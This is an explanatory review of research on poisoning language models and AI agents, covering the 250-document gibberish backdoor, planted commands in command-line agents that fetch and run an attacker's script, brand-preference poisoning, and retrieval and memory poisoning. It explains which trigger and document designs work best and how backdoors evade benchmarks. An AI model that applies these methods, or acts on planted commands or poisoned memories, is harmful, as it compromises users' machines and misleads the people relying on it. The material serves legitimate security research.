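# How little attacker-controlled text is needed to steer AI systems that read the web

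## Where attacker-written text enters an AI system and how its amount is counted

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted 250 documents in the training text of language models of four sizes. Every model learned to produce gibberish after a particular phrase, even though the largest had trained on more than twenty times as much text as the smallest.

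Language models learn from text that strangers wrote, and products built on them take in more of it. An AI search engine looks up web pages before it answers, and an AI agent (a model that can act, for instance by browsing or running commands) may keep notes on what it has read. Some of those strangers write to change what the system does, which security researchers call poisoning. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the 250-document study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, points out that training data includes personal websites and blog posts, so anyone with a web page can try. Earlier work on pretraining had mostly assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the training text. If so, a larger collection would be safer, because even a small percentage of an enormous corpus is more text than anyone could plausibly insert.

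Some sources define "poisoning" more narrowly. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) counts only attacks on training and fine-tuning, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also places poisoning at the training stage. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) includes attacks on the data stores that a finished system searches while it runs. The broad sense is better for studying how much text an attacker needs, because one web page can affect a system at any of these points.

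### Some vocabulary

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters are the numbers it uses to predict the next token from the preceding ones, and training adjusts these numbers. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text from a huge corpus. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant or an agent.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, built small command-line agents using the whole training sequence. They pretrained on 100 billion tokens of web text, then fine-tuned on worked examples of following instructions and using tools. They then used preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and gets a reward when a checker accepts the result.

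A common rule of thumb is to use a corpus of about 20 tokens per parameter. Researchers call this compute-optimal, meaning that it gets the most out of a given amount of computing power. The models that Souly and colleagues covered ranged from 600 million parameters, for which the rule gives 12 billion tokens, to 13 billion parameters, for which it gives 260 billion.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only in the presence of a trigger, which can be a word, a string or a situation. Hu and colleagues tried a string that practically never occurs in ordinary text and a family of ordinary-looking file paths. The attacker has to put the rare string somewhere the agent will read it, whereas the victim's own request supplies the file path. Because the model behaves normally without the trigger, a standard evaluation can miss the backdoor.

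The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the system does what the attacker wanted, but studies differ in how they measure success. Hu and colleagues give each prompt 32 attempts and count a success if any one of them produces the attacker's command, reasoning that a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times. For the gibberish attack, Souly and colleagues instead measured how much less predictable the model's output became after the trigger. The number of documents an attack needs therefore depends partly on how a study defines success.

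### One web page, four ways in

Suppose someone puts up a page claiming that one brand of water filter is safer than all the others.

The page may end up in a pretraining corpus. Common Crawl has scanned the public web regularly since 2008 and publishes each scan as an open archive, as *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) describes, and developers filter such archives down to the text they train on. If the page survives the filtering, it slightly changes the model's parameters during pretraining. Deleting the page afterwards doesn't undo that change or remove the archived copy, which may be used to train the next model. The effect lasts as long as people use the model, unless later training removes it, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. Hu and colleagues found that planted commands could survive every stage of post-training, while Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues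 (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found that planted preferences for one company over another shrank considerably, most of all in the larger models they tested.

A web page is less likely to enter a fine-tuning set by accident than a pretraining set. Someone has to add its text, such as a contractor who writes training examples or a developer who downloads a public dataset that already contains it. Souly and colleagues note that developers often gather fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, but they add that the feasibility of this is less well studied. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) calls fine-tuning arguably the more accessible target. In *Trained to betray* (2026), Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, writing for Microsoft's security teams, treat poisoned datasets and ready-made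 poisoned models as a supply-chain risk for coding agents. Fine-tuning text enters training later than pretraining text and is part of a much smaller dataset. Its effect lasts until further training wears it away, which happened in some of Souly and colleagues' experiments.

The search route doesn't change the model itself. Before answering, the system searches a store of passages, called the retrieval collection, and gives the model the best matches along with the user's question. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (2025) describes how malicious passages in such a collection can mislead the answer. The water-filter page takes effect when somebody asks which filter to buy, and it stops working when it drops out of the index or other pages outrank it. Its effect may be brief, but the attacker doesn't have to wait for anyone to train a new model. According to AdNews' *Poison groups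 are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), coordinated groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to repeat the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies.

The last entry point is an agent's memory, the records it saves in one task and looks up in another. An agent that reads an attacker's page while comparing kitchen equipment might save "this brand is the safe one" as a fact. The page's text influences the agent when it writes the record and again whenever a later task retrieves it. Taking down the page does not remove the record, which lasts until someone deletes it. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* (2026) covers a threat model from security researchers at Forcepoint X-Labs, in which hidden text on a web page becomes a stored fact that an agent trusts weeks later, in tasks unrelated to the page.

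### Count and rate

The poison count is the number of poisoned items or tokens in a collection, and the poison rate is their share of the whole. If the collection grows while the count stays the same, the rate falls.

The poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' main experiment averaged about 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 420,000 tokens. The same 250 documents make up 0.0035% of a 12-billion-token corpus but 0.00016% of a 260-billion-token corpus, a rate lower by a factor of almost 22.

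Some earlier work assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the pretraining data. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of about 1,700 tokens each. One determined person could write 250 documents in a few weeks, or generate them in an afternoon, but getting 155,000 into a corpus would be much harder.

The number of documents is an imprecise measure because, as Anthropic remarks, an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one poisoned page could simply make that page longer. Counting tokens accounts for length but not for how the text is spread across training updates. When Souly and colleagues packed more poisoned samples into each batch (the group of texts that a model processes before it updates its parameters), the attack needed more samples in total. They guess that a model has to make a certain number of separate updates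 on poisoned text before it learns the behaviour. If that's right, one very long page may be less effective than 250 short ones with the same total number of tokens.

### How the number needed could grow

Let N be the size of the collection and m the smallest number of poisoned items that achieves the attacker's goal. A simple way to write the possibilities is

m ∝ N^b

With b = 0, the number of items needed, m, stays constant however large the collection, N, gets. With b = 1, m grows in proportion to the collection, which is what people assume when they state an attack as a percentage. With b between 0 and 1, the attacker needs more items for a larger collection, but a smaller share of it. The rate needed, m/N, changes as N^(b−1), so it falls as the collection grows for any b below 1.

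The table shows what each answer would mean for an attacker who needs 250 documents of 1,680 tokens each when the training text is 12 billion tokens, if that text then grows to 260 billion tokens. The middle row uses b = ½ only as an illustration.

| b | Documents needed at 260 billion tokens | Poison rate at that size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 0.00016% |
| ½ | about 1,160 | 0.00075% |
| 1 | about 5,400 | 0.0035% |

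Real curves need not follow a power law. For fine-tuning, Souly and colleagues fitted equations in which the number of poisoned examples rises roughly as log log N, which is slower than any positive power of N. Their equations imply that a fine-tuning set a hundred times larger needs only about three to five more poisoned examples for the same success rate, which would be very hard to tell from b = 0 in practice. They also warn that small changes to the data, or to the mathematical operations the fitting program is allowed to use, can produce a different equation, so the exact form deserves little weight.

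To estimate b, an experiment has to vary the size of the collection, and many do not. Hu and colleagues trained all three of their model sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, so a rate of 0.1% always meant 100 million poisoned tokens. Their results show how model size affects the attack, but they cannot show whether the attack depends on the number of poisoned tokens or on their share of the training data.

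Compute-optimal training makes a constant count of poisoned examples harder to interpret, because the model and the corpus grow together. More clean text might dilute the poison while a larger model learns more from each poisoned example, and the two effects could cancel out. A constant count would then be evidence only about larger corpora paired with larger models, not about larger corpora in general. Souly and colleagues partly addressed this by also training their two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text.

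### What the attacker wants

There is no strong reason to expect b to be the same for every attack, because attackers have different goals. An attacker may want to add a triggered behaviour, change a claim or preference, or damage the model's general quality. NIST similarly distinguishes backdoor attacks, targeted attacks that change the output on a small number of chosen cases, and "availability" attacks that degrade a model overall.

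Adding clean text doesn't teach the model what should normally follow a trigger that never occurs in ordinary text, so a constant count is at least plausible. The water-filter claim is different because a larger corpus probably contains more pages about water filters, and most of them contradict the attacker's claim. NIST describes attacks on a "subpopulation", meaning all the cases that share certain features, in which the number of poisoned samples needed is proportional to the subpopulation's size. Those attacks come from the literature on classifiers and may not carry over to language models. If they do, the relevant N for a claim is the amount of text on the same subject, and b is 1 whenever that text grows in proportion to the whole corpus. The total number of poisoned samples could still be small, since very little of the web is about water filters.

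General damage looks like the best candidate for b = 1. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a portion of the pretraining text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. They found that the damage Δ roughly follows

Δ ≈ C ε^a

where ε is the poison rate and C and a are constants fitted to the data. Since ε is m/N, an attacker who wants a given amount of damage needs

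m ≈ N (Δ/C)^(1/a)

which is proportional to N. This holds only as long as C and a stay put, and in their experiments both drifted with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues also used larger poison rates than backdoor studies do, precisely because they were after overall degradation. NIST likewise notes that a crude availability attack, which just mislabels training examples, may need a large percentage of the data.

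The 250-document attack is a backdoor, although Graf and colleagues list nonsense responses to certain phrases under degraded quality. The models produced gibberish only after the trigger and wrote normally otherwise, so the attack is not evidence that 250 documents could make a model worse in general.

### Placed, collected, used

Souly and colleagues put their 250 documents directly into the training data. An attacker on the open web can't do that, and most of what they write will never reach the training data. Graf and colleagues estimate that text aimed at the comment section of a randomly chosen crawled page has about a 0.13% chance of ending up in a final training corpus. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) searched the 443 million documents of a released corpus for 36 archived junk pages made by a tool that traps web crawlers, and found one.

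The poison count includes only items that make it into the collection. The number of pages an attacker has to tamper with can be hundreds of times larger, and a study that reports one number has not measured the other.

An attacker who gets text into a training corpus has little left to do, because the model trains on what the corpus contains. A passage in a retrieval collection or a record in an agent's memory has no effect until the system retrieves it, and even then the model may not act on it. *A Survey on Agentic Security* gives figures for two attacks that succeeded less often than their text was retrieved or stored. AgentPoison altered under 0.1% of the entries in an agent's memory or knowledge base. The system retrieved the poisoned entries in 81.2% of cases, but the attack succeeded from end to end in only 62.6%. In MINJA, where the attacker can only send the agent ordinary queries,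 98.2% of attempts to plant a record worked, and the average attack success rate was 76.8%.

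## Pretraining with a fixed number of poisoned documents

The gibberish attack is older than the 250-document result. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tried to plant four kinds of behaviour in models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters, and producing gibberish after a trigger was among the easiest. At a poison rate of 0.1%, some of their models answered almost every triggered prompt with gibberish, and even 0.001% had a measurable effect. They suggested that website owners could put the trigger on their own pages so that an AI system retrieving the text couldn't use it.

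But Zhang and colleagues trained all their models on the same 100 billion tokens, so a rate of 0.001% was always a million poisoned tokens. Nobody could tell from the results whether the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned tokens or on their share of the corpus. Souly and colleagues reused the attack but trained larger models on more data.

### Seventy-two models

Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on compute-optimal corpora of 12, 40, 140 and 260 billion tokens, respectively. They trained each size with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the corpus, which gives 12 configurations. Training the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text added 12 more. They ran each configuration three times with different random seeds, because results can vary by chance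 between training runs, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document consisted of a snippet of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. Such a document should be roughly 800 tokens long, about half the reported average of 1,680. Perhaps the random tokens, once converted to text, split into more tokens when the text is tokenized again. Because of this discrepancy, token counts for this attack may be off by a factor of two, and the number of documents is more reliable.

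### Measuring nonsense

The researchers chose gibberish as the target mostly for practical reasons, although an attacker has more to gain from stolen data or sabotaged code. A model fresh from pretraining only continues text and hasn't learned to refuse anything, so if it continues a harmful request with harmful text, nobody can tell whether a backdoor is at work. To test a trigger that switches off refusals, researchers would first have to put every model through post-training. Anthropic says that backdoors that insert vulnerable code also can't be measured reliably until after fine-tuning. Fluent models don't normally write gibberish at any stage, so the team could test each model at regular intervals during pretraining to see when the backdoor appeared.

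They measured it with perplexity, which expresses how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ )

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Ordinary prose is fairly predictable and scores low, while a string of random tokens scores high. A perplexity above 100, the level at which Zhang and colleagues counted a response as gibberish, means that the typical token had a probability below 1%.

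Souly and colleagues took 300 clean excerpts, had each model continue them with and without the trigger, and compared the average perplexity of the continuations. Without the trigger, the average stayed between about 25 and 50 for the smallest model and mostly below 30 for the others. They considered a rise of 50 enough to show clear degradation. The average doesn't show how many of the 300 continuations went wrong, so a rise of 240 could mean moderate nonsense in all of them or extreme nonsense in some.

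### What 100, 250 and 500 documents did

Models of all four sizes learned the backdoor from 250 poisoned documents, but none did from 100. With 250 documents, perplexity after the trigger rose by more than 200 in each model size. The figures below are approximate because they come from Anthropic's charts. For the two smaller models, the fourth column also covers the runs on half-size and double-size corpora.

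| Parameters | Training tokens | Poison rate with 250 documents | Poisoned documents seen when perplexity took off | Final rise in perplexity with 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 150–250 | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 100–200 | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 100–125 | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 100–125 | 400–500 |

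The failed attacks also indicate that the poison rate is not what determines success. A hundred documents failed to plant the backdoor in the 600-million-parameter model trained on its half-size corpus of 6 billion tokens, while 250 documents in 260 billion tokens succeeded in a larger model at a poison rate about 17 times lower. That comparison mixes two model sizes, but the smallest model shows a similar pattern on its own. In that model, 250 documents in 24 billion tokens planted the backdoor, even though the poison rate was almost 40% lower than in the failed 6-billion-token run.

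The point in training at which models learn the backdoor also fits the idea that the attack depends on the number of poisoned documents seen. Because these documents are placed at random, a model that has trained on 60% of its corpus has seen about 60% of them, or 150 out of 250. The smallest model reaches this point after 7 billion tokens and the largest after 156 billion. If a model needs to see a certain number of poisoned documents, then models of all sizes should learn the backdoor at about the same percentage of training, and doubling the number of poisoned documents should roughly halve that percentage.

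With 500 poisoned documents, the attack had almost no effect on any of the four model sizes until about 20–25% of the way through training, when the models had seen about 100 to 125 of the documents. Its effect then rose steeply in all four at about the same time. With 250 documents, the effect began to rise at about 45% of training in the 2-billion-parameter model, about 55–60% in the two largest and about 75% in the smallest.

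The attack only narrowly succeeded on the smallest model. At 75% of training, that model had been trained on almost 190 poisoned documents, with only about 60 still to come. Its final rise was also about half that of the others. With 200 documents, the attack might well have failed on the smallest model but succeeded on the largest.

Doubling the poison from 250 to 500 documents didn't make the final effect stronger. With 500, the four model sizes finished with perplexity after the trigger between about 355 and 460, no higher than the larger models had reached with 250. Past the threshold, perplexity mostly fluctuates. In the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter runs with 500 documents, it swung between roughly 340 and 620 before ending near 370. The point at which perplexity starts to rise sharply is therefore a better guide to how much poison the attack needs than the level it reaches.

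### How much growth "near-constant" leaves room for

The AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* puts the number of poisoned documents needed at "as little as 250". This was the smaller of the two numbers that worked. The team found that 100 documents did not work and tested nothing between 100 and 250, so the true minimum could be anywhere in that range and could differ between model sizes.

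A worst case puts a limit on the difference. Suppose the smallest model would have needed only 101 documents and the largest needed all 250. The requirement would then have grown by a factor of about 2.5 while the corpus grew by a factor of almost 22. In the formula m ∝ N^b, that gives

b ≈ ln 2.5 / ln 21.7 ≈ 0.3

So success and failure alone rule out that the number of poisoned documents needed grows in proportion to the corpus or to its square root, but they don't rule out slower growth. At b = 0.3, a corpus of 26 trillion tokens, a hundred times larger than the largest in the experiment, would need about 1,000 poisoned documents. An extrapolation that long deserves little trust, but even on this estimate, which is pessimistic for the attacker, one person with a text generator could produce enough documents.

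The curves do not support that worst case. Perplexity rose sharply after 150 to 250 poisoned documents in the smallest model and after 100 to 125 in the two largest, so the number needed seems to have fallen slightly. But the larger models also had more parameters, which may have more than offset any dilution.

The runs on half and double corpora are the best check on this, since they change the amount of clean text but not the model. In the 600-million-parameter model, the rise came at roughly the same number of poisoned documents whether the corpus held 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens, and the same was true of the 2-billion-parameter model at 20, 40 and 80 billion. This is good evidence against proportional growth, which would have quadrupled the number required. It is weaker evidence against slow growth, because the corpora span only a fourfold range and it is hard to tell exactly where the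 rise begins. If the threshold in the 2-billion-parameter model had risen from 100 documents on the smallest corpus to 200 on the largest, b would be 0.5, and that might not be obvious from the charts.

A model trained with 250 poisoned documents sees twice as much clean text between poisoned documents as a model trained with 500 in the same corpus. Yet when Souly and colleagues plotted perplexity against the number of poisoned documents seen so far, the two sets of curves nearly overlapped, most closely in the larger models.

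Chance variation limits the precision of these results. In the smallest model, the 250-document runs on the three corpus sizes ended with perplexities from about 200 to 420. Three seeds per configuration are enough to distinguish 250 documents from 5,000, but they could easily miss a drift of about 20%. "Near-constant" is a fair description if it is not taken as an exact law.

### From English to German

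In the 72-model experiment, the number of poisoned documents was nearly the same as the number of training updates that included poison, because documents scattered through a large corpus rarely share a batch. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced a family of open language models, used batches of about 2.1 million tokens. At that size, a corpus of 12 billion tokens makes about 5,700 batches, and 250 poisoned documents would typically land in about 245 different ones. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, practically every poisoned document would land in a different batch.

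Souly and colleagues separated the two quantities by poisoning the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. Pythia's developers had published 154 saved copies of each model from different points in its training, so the team could resume training from one of these copies with the original settings and choose what went into each batch.

Souly and colleagues also trained models to switch from English to German after the trigger, partly to check that their result wasn't specific to gibberish. To make each poisoned example, they inserted the trigger at a random point in an ordinary passage and replaced the next 300 tokens with a German translation. The language of a model's output is easy to check, and a more capable model has no particular advantage on the test. The researchers also consider the switch a less trivial change than gibberish, in which the model's output collapses.

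They varied the share of poisoned examples within a poisoned batch and how often poisoned batches occurred, with overall poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. When the share within a batch was fixed, the model needed the same number of poisoned examples to learn the backdoor however rarely the poisoned batches occurred, so extra clean batches in between only delayed it.

When the poison was packed more densely, the attack needed more poisoned examples but slightly fewer training steps. Doubling the density would halve the steps if only the number of examples mattered, and would leave them unchanged if only the number of updates mattered. The small drop is closer to the second case, which fits the team's guess that separate updates matter.

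The number of updates can't be the only factor, though. In another test, the team fed the model batches made up entirely of poisoned examples, and four batches were enough for a high attack success rate. That is only four updates, but they contain 4,096 examples and about 1.2 million tokens of German. The gibberish backdoors became effective after a hundred or more updates with about one poisoned document in each. The comparison is loose because the behaviours, models and training settings all differ, but it suggests that an attacker needs fewer poisoned examples when they are spread over more updates. Developers who shuffle their training data spread the examples out without the attacker having to do so.

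The Pythia runs support the idea that the number of poisoned documents matters, but they tested it at much higher poison rates than the main experiment. Even their lowest rate, 0.1%, is about 600 times the rate of 250 documents in 260 billion tokens.

Souly and colleagues also used the all-poison batches to test whether a model that has already trained on more text is harder to corrupt. They gave ten of the batches to copies of the model saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of the full run's 143,000 training steps. At about 2.1 million tokens a step, the earliest copy had trained on some 73 billion tokens and the latest on almost 300 billion. All three had learned the language switch well after four batches. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, normally falls during training, so the team held it at the same low value for all three copies. When they used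 the original learning rates, the number of batches needed hardly changed, but the earliest copy gave noisier results.

From these runs they fitted an equation for the attack success rate:

ASR = 0.0047^(0.37^β)

Here β is the amount of poison, and the equation fits the reported results if β counts all-poison batches. It gives about 14% after one batch, 48% after two, 76% after three and 90% after four. The equation has no term for the amount of clean text, while the fine-tuning equations include one with a very weak effect. But the Pythia fit rests on only a fourfold range of clean text, all of which came before the poison. It shows that earlier training on clean text gave the model little protection, but it doesn't show whether clean text mixed in with the poison or added after it would protect the model.

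### Clean training after the poison

To test how later clean text affects the backdoor, Souly and colleagues took the copy of the model saved after 142,000 training steps, trained it on five batches of only poisoned text, and then continued with ordinary text to the end of the original schedule. The attack success rate fell slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. In a decline of that kind, going from 10 clean steps to 100 lowers the rate about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

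The clean stretch lasted only 995 steps, or about 2 billion tokens, which is too short to show whether a backdoor planted early in pretraining would survive hundreds of billions of clean tokens. Souly and colleagues think that continued clean training may eventually remove backdoors in some settings. The 72-model experiment hardly tested this, because the training data included poisoned documents until the end.

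Just after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger, which could reveal the backdoor. Clean training helped the attacker because these errors mostly disappeared well before the backdoor did. Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning earlier in training makes a backdoor harder to detect.

Standard benchmarks wouldn't have exposed the poisoning either. After the five poisoned batches and 995 clean steps, the model scored within one percentage point of the unpoisoned original on all eight benchmarks the team tried. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the original scored 75.8% and the poisoned model 75.6%.

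### Larger corpora and more harmful behaviour

The largest corpus in these experiments, 260 billion tokens, is small compared with those used in real training runs. Dolma, the open collection from which Zhang and colleagues drew their 100 billion tokens, contains about 2 trillion. Anthropic says it is unclear how far the trend will hold as models grow.

Evidence is especially lacking for small models trained on very large corpora. Developers often go well past 20 tokens per parameter, and the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model had about 43. Souly and colleagues went up to 40, and only with their two smallest models. If extra parameters have been offsetting the extra clean text, the attack should start to need more documents when the corpus grows and the model doesn't, but the fourfold range they tested may be too narrow to show this.

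During pretraining, the researchers planted only harmless backdoors, which made models produce gibberish or switch to German. Their fine-tuning experiments included one that made models comply with harmful requests. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers had found it harder to backdoor code or bypass safety guardrails than to produce gibberish, so the 250-document figure may not apply to those attacks.

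The 72 models also never went through post-training. In a smaller test, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model to answer in English, and the language switch almost vanished. Hu and colleagues later tested their malicious-command backdoor with 250 poisoned documents in models of 600 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. After clean post-training, the attack success rate was 0% at every size, though they ran each configuration only once.

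## Planting commands and preferences that last through post-training

An attacker who wants to run code on someone's machine, or to make a chatbot favour one brand of car, has to teach the model something harder to learn than producing gibberish, and the behaviour has to survive the rest of the developer's training.

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues put models poisoned at a rate of 0.1% through fine-tuning and preference training, and called an attack persistent if it still had a measurable effect afterwards. Three of their four attacks persisted. One made the model produce gibberish after a trigger, another made it repeat the private text in its prompt, and the third made it favour a particular product or a false fact without any trigger. The fourth attack, a trigger meant to switch off refusals, did not persist. Poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones, although they often became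 incoherent after the trigger. The researchers suspect that the models were too weak to learn such a complex behaviour.

Only the gibberish attack was tested at lower rates. It lasted through post-training even at 0.001%, and was about as strong at 0.01% as at 0.1%. For the other attacks, the smallest amount of planted text anyone had shown to have a lasting effect was 100 million tokens.

### A command that survives agent training

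The command-line agents that Hu and colleagues built are a much harder test. The planted command downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The command is always the same, but the attacker can rewrite the script at any time without changing the model again. All the post-training data was clean.

The team wrote two kinds of poisoned document. Demonstrations were imitation chat transcripts in which the assistant answers a request containing the trigger with the command. Declarations were ordinary technical prose that stated the link between trigger and command as fact. Declarations worked far better. With an everyday file path as the trigger and a poison rate of 0.1%, the attack success rate in the finished 4-billion-parameter agent was 92.7% for declarations and 3.2% for demonstrations. Declarations are also harder for developers to filter out of their data, because they don't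 have the telltale format of a chat transcript.

The backdoor worked more often after post-training. Right after pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter models gave the command on 30.2% of prompts, averaged over three training runs, and the 1.7-billion-parameter models on 2.9%. Fine-tuning on clean examples raised these rates to 92.0% and 55.9%. Hu and colleagues explain that the pretrained models hadn't yet learned the chat format used in the test prompts. Preference training and reinforcement learning then changed the rates little.

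The trigger also worked for file paths that did not appear in any poisoned document. After fine-tuning, the largest models gave the command on 92.0% of prompts with new paths and 92.2% of prompts with paths from the poisoned documents, so they had learned the general pattern instead of memorizing particular paths.

A rate of 0.1% sounds small, but here it comes to about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as the gibberish attack needed.

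### One attempt or thirty-two

The 92.7% figure is the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts contained the attacker's command. In a single attempt, the same agents gave the command 50.9% of the time. The relative gap is wider in the smaller models, with rates of 51.9% and 10.9% at 1.7 billion parameters, and 13.1% and 0.7% at 600 million.

The any-of-32 figure applies to an attacker who can wait for one break-in at a large company, while the single-attempt figure applies to one user making one request.

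The two figures together also give some idea of how the successes are distributed. If every prompt had the same chance p of producing the command in one attempt, the share of prompts with at least one success in 32 would be

1 − (1 − p)³²

In the best run with the other trigger, a rare string, p was about 4%, which would give 73%, but the actual figure was 20%. So the successes cluster on a minority of prompts, and most prompts are safe however often the user repeats them. An attacker who could identify the susceptible prompts would succeed much more often than the average rate.

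These rates count commands that the model wrote. The team had another language model judge whether a sample of the commands would work, and it judged that 98.5% of those from the file-path attack would download and run the script if pasted into a terminal.

The rare string did much worse than the file path, succeeding on 10.5% of prompts and 1.8% of single attempts at 4 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues conclude that everyday triggers are more dangerous. They may well be right, but the test prompts also differed. The file paths came in requests to set something up, where downloading and running a script is natural. The rare string came in unrelated tasks, such as checking files or logs, and the team had removed any request to download or install something. The controls without a trigger were also file-and-log tasks, plus a standard test set. None of them tested how often a poisoned agent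 would give the command in a setup request with an innocent path, so some of the 92.7% may be due to the kind of request rather than the path.

### From 500,000 documents down to 250

Hu and colleagues also ran the attack with far fewer declarations. The table shows the any-of-32 success rate after all post-training. Each figure comes from a single run, except in the rows for 500,000 documents, which are averages of three runs.

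| Trigger | Poisoned documents | 600 million parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string | 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | not run |
| Rare string | 2,500 | 0.1% | not run | 1.4% |
| Rare string | 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |
| Rare string | about 500,000 | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| File path | 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| File path | 2,500 | 0.0% | 0.0% | not run |
| File path | about 500,000 | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |

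In the runs with 500,000 documents, all three model sizes trained on 100 billion tokens. In the runs with fewer documents, each size trained on its own compute-optimal corpus of 15, 40 or 100 billion tokens.

The single runs are too noisy to rank the doses. At 4 billion parameters, 2,500 documents did better than 50,000. At 1.7 billion, 50,000 documents gave 20.8%, while the best of the three runs with 500,000 documents reached only 9.4%. The smaller clean corpus might explain part of that, but chance can easily explain most of it. The three full-dose runs with the rare string at 4 billion parameters ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%, and those with the file path at 1.7 billion ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. When the team plotted how the attack weakens at lower doses, they started from the 20.0% run, so the drop looks steeper than it would from the average.

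The zero results are more informative. None of the five runs with 250 documents ever produced the command, though each was tested on about 1,000 prompts with 32 attempts per prompt. So 250 documents of this kind probably don't reliably plant a command in models of these sizes, but they might sometimes. If the backdoor took hold in one training run out of five on average, all five runs would still show zero about a third of the time.

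The 1.4% rate from 2,500 documents looks like a real but tiny effect. It represents roughly 22 commands in 32,000 attempts, and the same model never gave the command on the same tasks without the trigger. On a second set of prompts, with the trigger at a random position in the request, the rate was 1.7%. A training run with another seed might produce a rate of zero or one several times as high.

The documents were also short. Judging by the rates that Hu and colleagues report, each had about 200 tokens, so 250 of them had about 50,000. The 250 gibberish documents had about 420,000 tokens by the reported average, or perhaps half that. The failed attack therefore used between an eighth and a quarter as many poisoned tokens, so the run with 2,500 documents, which also mostly failed, is the fairer comparison.

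The largest gap in the table is at the bottom right. The file path in the 4-billion-parameter model is by far the best combination for the attacker, but the team tested it only with 250 and 500,000 documents. If a few thousand documents can plant a working command in a model of this size, one would expect to see it with this combination.

Planting a command probably takes well over 250 poisoned documents, and the data are too noisy to tell whether that number grows with the corpus or stays nearly constant, as it does for gibberish.

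### Brand preferences, counted in tokens

A preference has no trigger to set it apart from ordinary text. Graf and colleagues planted preferences for one company over a rival, using three pairs from Zhang and colleagues: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, and Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favour the attacker's company, then used 40 as poison and kept 20 for testing. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, each on 40 tokens per parameter, at poison rates of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1%.

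To score a model, the researchers took two versions of each test answer, identical except that the company names were swapped, and checked which version the model gave a higher probability. Clean models favoured the attacker's company in 52–55% of cases. This rose to 72–74% at the highest poison rate.

The researchers present their results by rate, and at the lowest rate the shift grows steadily with model size, from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. That looks as if larger models were more easily swayed. But the corpus grows with the model, so a fixed rate also means 20 times as many poisoned tokens. The count follows from their set-up:

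poisoned tokens = 40 × parameters × poison rate

The next table, which is not in the original paper, is recalculated on that basis. It sorts the results by count and omits those above 3 million poisoned tokens, where the shift before fine-tuning levels off at about 19 to 21 points.

| Poisoned tokens | Parameters | Corpus (tokens) | Shift after pretraining | Shift after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
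| 26,000 | 65 million | 2.6 billion | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 60,000 | 150 million | 6 billion | +4.7 | +3.1 |
| 104,000 | 260 million | 10.4 billion | +6.5 | +4.2 |
| 260,000 | 65 million | 2.6 billion | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 28.4 billion | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 52 billion | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 600,000 | 150 million | 6 billion | +16.0 | +5.3 |
| 1.04 million | 260 million | 10.4 billion | +15.1 | +2.9 |
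| 2.6 million | 65 million | 2.6 billion | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 2.84 million | 709 million | 28.4 billion | +17.6 | +2.7 |

Across models, the shift after pretraining almost always increases with the number of poisoned tokens. With 260,000 to 284,000 poisoned tokens, the 65-million-parameter model shifted by 9.5 points and the 709-million-parameter model by 11.1, although the larger model's pretraining corpus was 11 times larger. With about ten times as many poisoned tokens, the shifts were 18.6 and 17.6 points, respectively.

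One pair of models fits less well, because with roughly equal counts, the 150-million-parameter model moved by 16.0 points and the 1.3-billion-parameter model by only 11.2. The difference could be due to dilution or to noise, since each company pair had only 20 test questions.

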